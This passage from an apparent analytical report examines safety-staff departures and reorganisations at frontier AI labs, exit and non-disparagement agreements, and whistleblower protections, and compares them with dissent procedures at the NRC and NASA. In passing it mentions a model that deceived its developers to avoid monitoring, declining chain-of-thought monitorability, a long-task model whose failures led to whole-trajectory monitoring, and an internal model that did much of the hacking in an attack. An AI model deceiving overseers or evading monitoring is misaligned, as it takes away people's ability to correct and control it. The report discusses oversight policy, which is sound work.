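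The letter is therefore good evidence that OpenAI staff could discuss the industry's dangers in July 2026. It cannot show whether they felt free to criticise their own company, and it came too early to show any effect of the dismissals. A similar letter after October would be a much better test, especially if OpenAI's leaders had not endorsed it.

### The arguments for staying and leaving

People who stay can see unreleased models and argue about them before a launch. They can also tell when a reassuring public statement leaves something out. If they leave, the company may hire someone less cautious or leave the post unfilled.

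Leaving makes it easier to criticise the company in public. NPR reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew lawmakers' attention. Evan Hubinger expressed much the same fear as Coxon while keeping his job at Anthropic, but he was responding to Coxon, and probably few people outside the field would have noticed him otherwise. Resigning can also be a refusal to lend the company credibility. If readers trust a safety report because they respect the person who oversaw it, that person may mislead them by staying after losing trust in the tests.

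Hirschman pointed out that people cannot always escape a problem by leaving. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society shaped by the state schools. Safety researchers who resign still live in a world with the company's models, so they have a reason to keep arguing from outside. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who both left OpenAI in 2024, signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working at other companies. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

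A short calculation shows how much depends on the replacement. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who gets ten serious problems fixed each year leaves. Her post stays empty for four months, and then someone else does the job for the rest of a two-year period.

| What happens | Problems fixed in two years |
|---|---|
| She stays and speaks freely | 20 |
| She leaves; the replacement fixes ten a year | 16.7 |
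| She leaves; the replacement fixes eight a year | 13.3 |
| She leaves; the replacement fixes four a year | 6.7 |
| She stays but speaks up less, and fixes four a year | 8 |

If the replacement fixes eight problems a year, the company loses 6.7 fixes when she leaves, not all 20. She would need to do at least that much good elsewhere to make up for it. If she joins another lab, she should count only what she adds beyond the person it would otherwise have hired.

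The table rests on weak assumptions. It gives all problems equal weight, although preventing one catastrophe could matter more than everything else she does. It also rests on the assumption that her reason for leaving doesn't affect who replaces her, but a company that found her difficult may look for someone quieter. The table leaves out her colleagues, too. If her departure makes each of ten teammates 3 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected number of further departures rises by 0.3. Her work may also help the company release stronger models sooner, which she might consider a harm.

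The last row shows the risk of staying for the sake of influence and then keeping quiet to protect it. An employee who did this would achieve less than a replacement who fixed eight problems a year, although a replacement under the same pressure might soon become just as quiet. One precaution is for her to decide in advance what would make her leave, such as an order to remove a bad result from a safety report, and to tell a trusted friend outside the company. Otherwise she may accept a series of small compromises that she would have refused all at once.

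In their letter, the three dismissed OpenAI researchers asked their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and Wang called on employees to "take a stand now" against what she saw as a pattern of pushing people out. None of the three urged colleagues to resign, so in Hirschman's terms they were asking for voice rather than exit. An employee who agreed with them would be safer speaking up alongside many colleagues than alone, because a company can dismiss three people far more easily than 300.

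## How companies replace lost staff, and where leavers go

When a safety researcher leaves, the company can give the work to a new hire or an existing employee, divide it among several teams, ask outsiders to do part of it, automate it, or stop doing it. Executives often choose several of these, so people who know the name of a new head of safety still know little about who will do the rest of the work.

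### What each option restores

| Option | What it can restore | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hire from outside | People; experience of other organisations' methods | Knowledge of this company's models and tests |
| Promote from within | Leadership and local knowledge, almost at once | Someone to do the promoted person's old job |
| Spread the work across teams | Most of the people and their technical skill | A shared budget; a leader who sees every risk and can object |
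| Close the team and stop the work | Nothing, though it frees staff for other safety work | Everything the team did |
| Rely on outside evaluators | Extra skill; a channel for bad news that managers do not control | Power over launches; daily access to unreleased models |
| Automate the work | Hours spent on tests that people already know how to design | Judgement about new problems; a person who might object |

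OpenAI had trouble keeping anyone in charge of its Preparedness team. In mid-2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job related to AI reasoning, according to Fortune (2025). Two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the team. Weng left the company and Candela moved to lead recruiting, so by late 2025 the team had no permanent head, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI advertised the post that December with a base salary of $550,000 plus shares. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and about five months later it gave him a different job.

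OpenAI's advertisement asked for experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, and for the ability to turn research findings into working controls. Many people with these skills already work for a rival company or an outside evaluator. OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic, which left a vacancy there.

Promoting existing staff is quicker. Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems in July 2026, had already led safety teams at OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. But promotion works only while a company still has experienced staff. Besides Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI that month lost Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of its safety teams, Axios reported.

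An interim head also starts with less authority. Someone who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to avoid a fight with the executives who will make the appointment. Jain doesn't seem to have been timid, at least in public, and bluntly explained why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company sometimes gives part of a job to new staff before the person doing it leaves. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage's role at OpenAI shrank as the company hired policy specialists with experience in government and politics. Brundage had once worked on methods for testing safety and on current questions of AI governance, but by 2024 he worked only on preparing for AGI. Meyer suggested that losing his economics team to the new chief economist might have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not give this as a reason.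 Growth in a policy department can therefore make a loss of safety research harder to notice, because someone hired to negotiate with governments may have neither the time nor the training to question a safety test.

Outside evaluators bring skills that a company may lack, and they can publish findings that its managers would prefer to keep quiet. They cannot delay a launch unless the company gives them that power. They also work best with knowledgeable staff inside the company, so a company that replaced such staff with evaluators would make the evaluators' job harder. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter to OpenAI that safety staff see risks before anyone else but rely on outside experts to work out how to address them.

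Bringing in outside researchers has similar limits. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety work at the lab, The Next Web reported. A fellow may find a problem employees missed, but permanent staff still have to run the tests before each launch.

Automation can replace many hours of routine testing, but it helps less with failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Software can now rerun those tests with fewer staff than before. An AI system might also have spotted the original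 failures, but the company would still have needed someone with the authority to pause access.

### The teams OpenAI closed or merged

On 17 May 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help reach its safety goals. It put John Schulman in charge of the science of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months later.

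OpenAI's explanation made some sense, because researchers who want to study the newest models may get access more easily if they work on the teams that build them. But the change also left no team to claim the rest of the promised computing power.

By the end of that month, OpenAI's board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing the company's safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). The committee added board-level oversight, but it could not do the research that Superalignment had been set up to do.

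The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the other staff joined various teams. Brundage wrote that he was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team Achiam was building. In the statement Meyer quoted, OpenAI welcomed Brundage's plans for independent research but gave no reason for dividing his team.

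The economists may have lost some independence when they moved. Under Brundage, they belonged to a team that advised OpenAI on whether it was ready for AGI. Afterwards they worked under Chatterji, who by 2025 reported to the executive in charge of OpenAI's public affairs. That reporting line did not necessarily cause the pressure that Tom Cunningham complained of.

Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team early in 2026. According to Platformer, the team existed to promote the company's stated mission. The Next Web's description of it as the successor to Superalignment is misleading, because Superalignment was a research team with a large claim on computing power.

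OpenAI gave a similar reason to the one it gave in 2024. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, described the change as part of a wider effort to integrate safety and mission work into other teams. Any project from AGI Readiness now needed its third team in less than two years. OpenAI has not said which projects continued after both moves.

Some safety work continues after other staff take it over. Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and produced the first several safety reports. David Robinson and his colleagues later took over the reports. OpenAI had not announced a successor to Robinson by 3 October 2026, according to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. However, he had only just left, and the rest of his team could presumably continue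 the work.

The July 2026 change was a merger. OpenAI kept Heidecke's post but added a level of management above it. Jain, the interim head, would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI said it wanted to involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models and launches.

The disputed change to Preparedness came later that month. After the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team to streamline the company before selling shares, OpenAI told reporters that it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally mentioned staff cuts, but Engadget then apologised for inaccurate information and said that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI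 to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

Both sides describe nearly the same arrangement. The specialists remained, and no single person below Jain was responsible for all of their subjects. OpenAI had tried something similar in 2025, when a spokesperson said preparedness work was spread across several teams. The main danger is that specialists could miss a risk that spans their subjects. One leader might find a model's hacking skill tolerable and another might find its ability to improve itself tolerable, even though the two together would let it break into the computers it needed to train a better version. Jain could notice this, but also had to run every other part of safety.

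### Whether safety belongs inside research

The main argument for merging safety into research is that safety researchers can then ask for changes during training, when they are easier to make. By the time a separate team receives a finished model, the company has spent a great deal of money on it and customers may be waiting. The Next Web added that a company can end up filing a central risk team's warnings and forgetting them, because the people writing the assessments work apart from the people building the models.

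However, an executive in charge of both research and safety has to settle arguments between them. Suppose a safety team wants another month of tests and a research team wants to start training the next model. If each team has its own executive, the disagreement reaches the chief executive or the board. If both report to the same person, that person can settle it privately, and nobody higher up may learn about it. The merged structure may therefore produce fewer recorded objections even if staff have just as many.

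According to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*, Glaese was already head of alignment as well as a vice-president of research. That background makes the merger look less like a takeover by people with no interest in safety. But executives who care about safety can still face a conflict of interest, because they will find it harder to recommend holding back a model if their success depends partly on better models.

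OpenAI does not publish the headcounts or budgets that would show which effect is stronger. The seven members of Mission Alignment kept jobs at the company, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone in Preparedness had lost theirs, so probably few people left OpenAI because of the reorganisations. The changes may still have reduced the time staff spent on safety, since someone who moves to a product team can keep the same title and spend half the week on other work.

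Publications are also weak evidence of how well the new structure works. OpenAI's account of the long-task model is unusually frank about a failure, but the company published it on 20 July 2026, ten days after news of the merger. The work must have begun under the old structure, so the new one deserves little credit for it.

The best public evidence on whether safety staff can still stop a model comes from OpenAI. In early August, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. In September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that merging safety into research did not make it impossible to stop a model. But both came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when lawmakers and customers were watching and a pause was easier to defend. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. A disagreement over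 a borderline result, at a time of less outside scrutiny, would better test whether safety staff can still win such disputes.

A company can get much of the benefit of both structures by placing safety staff inside research teams while letting the head of safety take disagreements directly to the board, without the research executive's permission. This would slow some decisions, and it would work only if board members were willing to overrule executives who know far more about the models than they do.

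### Where people went

Safety staff have moved in both directions between frontier labs and the organisations that monitor them. The table lists moves by some of the people already discussed and by Scandinaro. Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute between jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the position paper he started with Balesni and Wang, gives the institute as his affiliation.

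| Who | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike and John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2024 | Meyer |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | A new company of his own, 2024 | Meyer |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up | The Next Web |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Independent policy research and advocacy, 2024 | Brundage |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic, then Britain's AI Security Institute | OpenAI | Korbak and colleagues; *Chain of Thought Monitorability* |
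| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Korbak and colleagues |
| Jasmine Wang | Britain's AI Security Institute | OpenAI, 2025 | Korbak and colleagues |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI, 2026 | The Next Web |

Former lab employees have also helped to scrutinise AI companies from outside. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Paul Christiano worked there before he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

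Moves into the labs are easy to overlook because a new job at OpenAI is rarely reported as a loss for the previous employer. When Balesni joined OpenAI, Apollo Research lost a founding member. Wang, who had interned on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, returned to the company from the British institute. Few charities or governments can match OpenAI's salaries. If their best testers keep leaving for the companies they test, outside scrutiny will suffer even as the companies' own safety teams improve. Testers who hope for a job at a lab may also hesitate to embarrass it.

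A company can also benefit from hiring someone who has tested models from outside. Such a person knows how little evaluators sometimes learn from a company's answers, and can help the company give better ones. The new hire may also persuade colleagues to trust an evaluator they have never met.

### Loss, transfer or gain

A company is worse off when an employee leaves, unless that person was doing the job badly. Whether the wider field is also worse off depends on how much the person could have achieved by staying compared with what they can achieve where they go next.

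Suppose two companies each have 20 safety staff and a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a given year. Suppose also that this chance doubles if a company loses ten useful staff and halves if it gains ten. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one company misses a flaw is 19 per cent. If ten useful staff move from the first company to the second, the companies' individual chances become 20 and 5 per cent, and the chance that at least one misses a flaw rises to 24 per cent. The total number of safety staff is the same, but the overall risk is higher because the first company's risk rose by more than the second's fell.

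The answer is different if the first company had refused those ten people the computing power they needed, so that their work made no difference. Its chance of missing a flaw was then already 20 per cent before they left, and the combined chance was 28 per cent. Their move now reduces the combined chance to 24 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what matters about Leike's move to Anthropic. If his complaints about computing power were accurate and Anthropic gave him more, the field may have gained from it. OpenAI could also benefit if he published a method it could use. But he could no longer examine OpenAI's unreleased models, and if those turned out to be the most dangerous ones, his skills would be more useful there. A start-up with weaker models would gain an expert, but the expert would have fewer dangerous capabilities to study.

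Someone who leaves for a charity or university loses access to any company's internal models. When Brundage accepted this in 2024, he expected to lose some information about the latest technology but thought enough was public to show the need for urgent action. He also believed that the labs' technology was not far ahead of what the public could use. That became harder to believe in 2026, when an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack.

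Policy research suffers less than technical testing from this loss of access. For years after leaving, a former employee can explain to lawmakers how launch reviews work, as long as the company doesn't change them much, but knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within months. Brundage thought outsiders had the advantage more often in policy research than in safety and security work.

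OpenAI offered Brundage funding, free computing power and early use of its models. When he left, he had not decided whether to accept, because he thought such help might compromise his independence or make others doubt it. An outside researcher who depends on a company's help has a reason to soften criticism, since the company can withdraw that help after an unwelcome report. A researcher who refuses it can criticise more freely but has less evidence to work from.

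Leavers strengthen outside scrutiny most when they join an organisation that already has access to their old employer's models and does not depend on that employer for money. They know which records exist and can tell when an answer sounds incomplete. Readers of their findings would still need to know about any unsold shares or old quarrels, and confidentiality agreements could prevent leavers from using some of what they know. If Korbak joined an outside evaluator, for instance, he would know what to ask about the declining monitorability of OpenAI's Astra models, but OpenAI, which dismissed him for a breach of trust, could refuse him access.

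## Contracts, whistleblower law and procedures for dissent

### What binds someone who leaves

Most people who join a technology company sign a confidentiality agreement, which normally still applies after they leave. It covers what they learned at work, such as code, test results and unreleased products, but they can still give opinions based on public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on widely known facts. It could stop a former tester from saying that the company's published testing period was too short, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow.

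Companies usually offer departing employees severance pay in return for a promise not to disparage the company, but shares give companies more leverage. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explained that shares often make up most of a technology worker's pay, because people accept a lower salary hoping for a large gain later. A private company can hurt a former employee by cancelling their shares or leaving them out of a share sale, although most people assume that "vested" shares, which an employee has fully earned, cannot be taken back.

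### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). It also left him free to talk about the agreement, unlike those who had signed.

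Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she wrote that employees who declined to sign the agreement, or broke it later, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

Sam Altman replied the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling shares, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and said he had not known about it.

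Vox then published leaked documents showing that OpenAI had pressured departing staff over their shares. Vox reported that Altman's signature was on company papers that allowed OpenAI to cancel shares, which made his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His other claim, that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, may well be true, but the threat could do harm without being carried out, by persuading people to sign and stay quiet.

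Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares and began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The release covered only one-sided agreements, not those in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI might have told only some of the people affected, and that anyone still bound could not complain. No public list shows who was released. But by early June, five former OpenAI employees had signed a critical open letter under their own names.

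### The "Right to Warn" letter

That letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory to criticise the industry under his own name while still working at a frontier lab.

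The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
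3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth promise is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate a leak. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, where one exists. They did not say who would decide that the process had failed. An employee might decide it had failed after a month of silence, while the company was still investigating.

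The large companies have since adopted parts of the first two promises. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline. Under Anthropic's safety rules from the same month, staff could report breaches of those rules anonymously and had a route to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns, having admitted that summer to using such clauses in some severance agreements. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and offers a helpline. By mid-2025, Google had not published a separate policy on reporting AI risks.

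None of the three companies is known to have accepted the fourth promise. Their policies also mostly omit the independent organisation included in the second and third promises, and in October 2026 Korbak and colleagues were still asking OpenAI for clear rules on contact with such organisations.

### Whom the law protects

A company may not follow its own policy, so staff also need to know what a court would enforce. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and her coauthors, who want stronger protection for AI workers, note that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

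California is the most important state for whistleblower protection in AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are based there. Its general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 also protects some staff who report a danger even when no law has been broken.

The new protection is narrow. The statute, as published by FindLaw, covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most safety staff would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an engineer who maintains the company's passwords would. The danger must also count as a "catastrophic risk" under the law, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's law covers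 serious danger to even one person.

Covered employees can take such a report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The company may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report each month on what they have done about it, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person.

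This channel is close to part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but using it does not guarantee protection against retaliation. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report. LawAI's analysts warn that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company dismissed them. The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

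The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which would not trouble one the size of OpenAI, so most of the deterrent comes from private lawsuits. The rules for these lawsuits help the employee. The employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. According to the text on FindLaw, a judge can order temporary relief before the trial and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

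Legislators narrowed SB 53 late in its passage, removing contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. AI companies often hire contractors to attack and test their models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the final version also dropped any mention of outside auditors, who would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans.

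The European Union's rules cover more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into national law, protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People can report to their company or directly to an authority, and the EU's AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act in time. If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, the employer must prove it had another good reason.

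The rights in the EU Whistleblower Directive depend on national courts and may do little to help someone employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract. The directive also covers only breaches of law, so a researcher who thinks a launch is reckless would have to identify a duty in the AI Act that the company had broken.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would fill some of the gaps in American law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. Someone who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

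Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It went to committee the same day and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but in August they still described the amendment as a proposal. In October three members of the House introduced a separate bill for whistleblowers at workplaces regulated by the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office.

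| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government; superiors; colleagues who can investigate | Damages; court orders |
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues who can investigate | Court orders; legal fees; company carries much of the burden of proof |
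| EU directive, with the AI Act | Workers of most kinds, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Company; authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation; employer must justify its action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Security weaknesses; breaches of federal law; poor response to a specific danger | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; superiors; colleagues who can investigate | Job back; double lost pay; damages |

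### If a researcher tells an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher on a safety team in California is helping an outside evaluator investigate an incident, with the company's approval. She knows of a second incident, in which a model deceived its developers to avoid monitoring. She believes the company should have reported it to the state and has not. She tells the evaluator, and the company dismisses her for sharing confidential information. This hypothetical case does not describe any of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

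Her biggest problem is that she told a private evaluator. An evaluator such as METR is not a government agency, a superior or a colleague, so neither Californian law protects what she told it, even though it might understand the incident better than anyone at the Attorney General's office. She would probably be protected if the evaluator belonged to the US government, because SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority". LawAI notes that SB 53 does not define this term and that it may not include members of Congress.

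Her position is much better if she had already told her manager about the missing report. That conversation could be protected, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for talking to the evaluator even if she had never complained internally. Emails from the days in between would then be important evidence. The company would have difficulty proving its case if managers started looking for a reason to dismiss her after the complaint. Its case would be much stronger if it had dismissed other people for similar disclosures to outsiders.

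She must also have had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, though she does not have to be right. If she spoke on the tenth day of a 15-day reporting period, she could not reasonably call the report overdue. If the incident fell outside the legal definition, as many alarming ones do, she could rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger, but only if she was a covered employee and had reason to fear catastrophic harm.

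| Change to the facts | Likely result in California |
|---|---|
| She tells only a private evaluator | No whistleblower protection |
| She tells her manager first, then the evaluator | First report protected; company may still defend the dismissal by pointing to the second |
| She tells the Attorney General after the deadline has passed | Protected if she had reasonable cause to think a report was due and missing |
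| She tells the Attorney General before the deadline | Protected only if she reasonably fears a catastrophe or another breach of the law |
| The evaluator is part of the US government | Probably protected, if the other conditions are met |
| She is a contractor | Probably no protection, unless a court treats her as an employee |

If the company's approval of the investigation covered the second incident, it might show that she broke no rule. The approval would not make her a whistleblower. Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so she would need another legal claim, such as a contract that limited the company's right to dismiss her.

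European law would probably treat her conversation in much the same way. The evaluator is not a public authority and usually does not run the company's reporting channel. The directive does let a company appoint an outside organisation to run that channel, and if hers had appointed this evaluator, her report would count as internal. A private conversation with the evaluator would not count as going public, so she could not rely on the exception for public disclosures.

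She would have a better argument under the proposed federal act, which protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate, even if that person is not an employee. An evaluator the company had engaged to investigate an incident might qualify. The company would reply that an independent evaluator does not work for it, and a court would have to decide.

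Companies are promising evaluators more access. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an employee could not rely on a moral commitment in court. A legislature could protect employees who disclose information to evaluators by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. It would need to decide who approves evaluators and how they must protect secrets, since a company could reasonably object if any small group could call itself an evaluator and collect confidential documents.

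### Procedures for disagreeing without leaving

Whistleblower law helps mainly after the relationship between employee and employer has broken down. Other industries have tried to settle technical disagreements earlier, so that people can object formally and keep working. Nuclear power and space flight are the best-known examples. David Robinson has urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry.

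At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, an employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel of people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. A senior manager then rules on it, and the employee can appeal. A quicker procedure, called non-concurrence, lets an employee refuse to endorse a draft document and attach their reasons.

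Michael Peck used the slower procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and he argued that it should not operate until its owner had shown that key equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his view in 2014 and later rejected his appeal. Peck stayed at the agency, and reviewers had to consider his argument and answer it in writing. But the process took more than a year while the reactors kept running, and the public learned of his objection from the Associated Press before the NRC had ruled on the appeal.

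Some NRC staff have been wary of the agency's internal procedure for dissent, even though it has existed for decades. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment at most American reactors. An internal study in 2018 found that some employees who had filed differing views believed their managers had retaliated against them.

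NASA changed its rules after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers had wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Investigators found that the managers responsible for the schedule also controlled the technical requirements. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control those requirements and approve any exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

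NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, then in 2006 spread it among engineering managers at its centres. The arrangement was publicly tested that June, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might again come loose from the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched in July and returned safely.

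Risky launches usually succeed, so the safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. The procedure worked to the extent that the two objectors explained their reasons before the launch, Griffin took responsibility for the decision, and neither objector had to resign to make his view known. Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator, so the objection does not seem to have ended his career. But independent engineers could not stop a launch that the head of the agency wanted.

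A frontier lab could copy some of this without much change. A year-long panel would be too slow for a model that goes on sale next week, but a tester could refuse to endorse a draft safety report and attach a page of reasons, which the board could receive before the launch. The company could reply in writing and publish both documents after removing anything dangerous. NASA's model would require a larger change, because the people who can refuse an exception to the safety framework would need a budget and a manager outside the research organisation.

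The comparison is imperfect because NRC and NASA employees work for the government, which generally cannot dismiss them as easily as a California company can dismiss its staff. They also have federal whistleblower protection that private employees lack. A lab that wanted its staff to use such a procedure would probably have to put similar protection into their contracts, including a promise that a formal objection could not affect their shares.

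## What changed in safety practice after departures

### Why cause is hard to prove

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add, within a year, a director who sat only on the foundation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website run by critics of the company. OpenAI would therefore have had to appoint somebody by late October even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that OpenAI chose the moment for its publicity value. That may be right, and the uproar after Coxon's resignation may also have affected the choice of person.

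Most changes that follow a departure are hard to attribute to it because they may have other causes. The incident that led an employee to resign may also have frightened executives into changing the rules. A law passed long before may take effect around the same time, and executives may also be responding to rivals' announcements or reporters' questions. Before crediting a departure with a change, it helps to know what the company did differently, whether the work had started earlier, and whether anyone involved gave the departure as the reason. It also matters whether the company carried out the change, since promises are easy to make under pressure.

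Researchers often isolate the effect of a departure by comparing the company with a similar one that lost nobody. In an invented example, a company increases the time it gives outside testers from 10 days to 16 after a resignation, while a rival with no resignation goes from 10 days to 14. The rival's four extra days presumably come from incidents and laws that affected both companies, so the resignation accounts for about two of the first company's six extra days.

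Comparing companies doesn't work well for measuring the effect of a departure from a frontier lab. There are only a few such labs, their staff read the same news, and a resignation at one can change behaviour at another. Coxon left Anthropic, and within four days OpenAI had also made a promise about outside evaluators. A comparison of the two companies would miss any effect the departure had on both.

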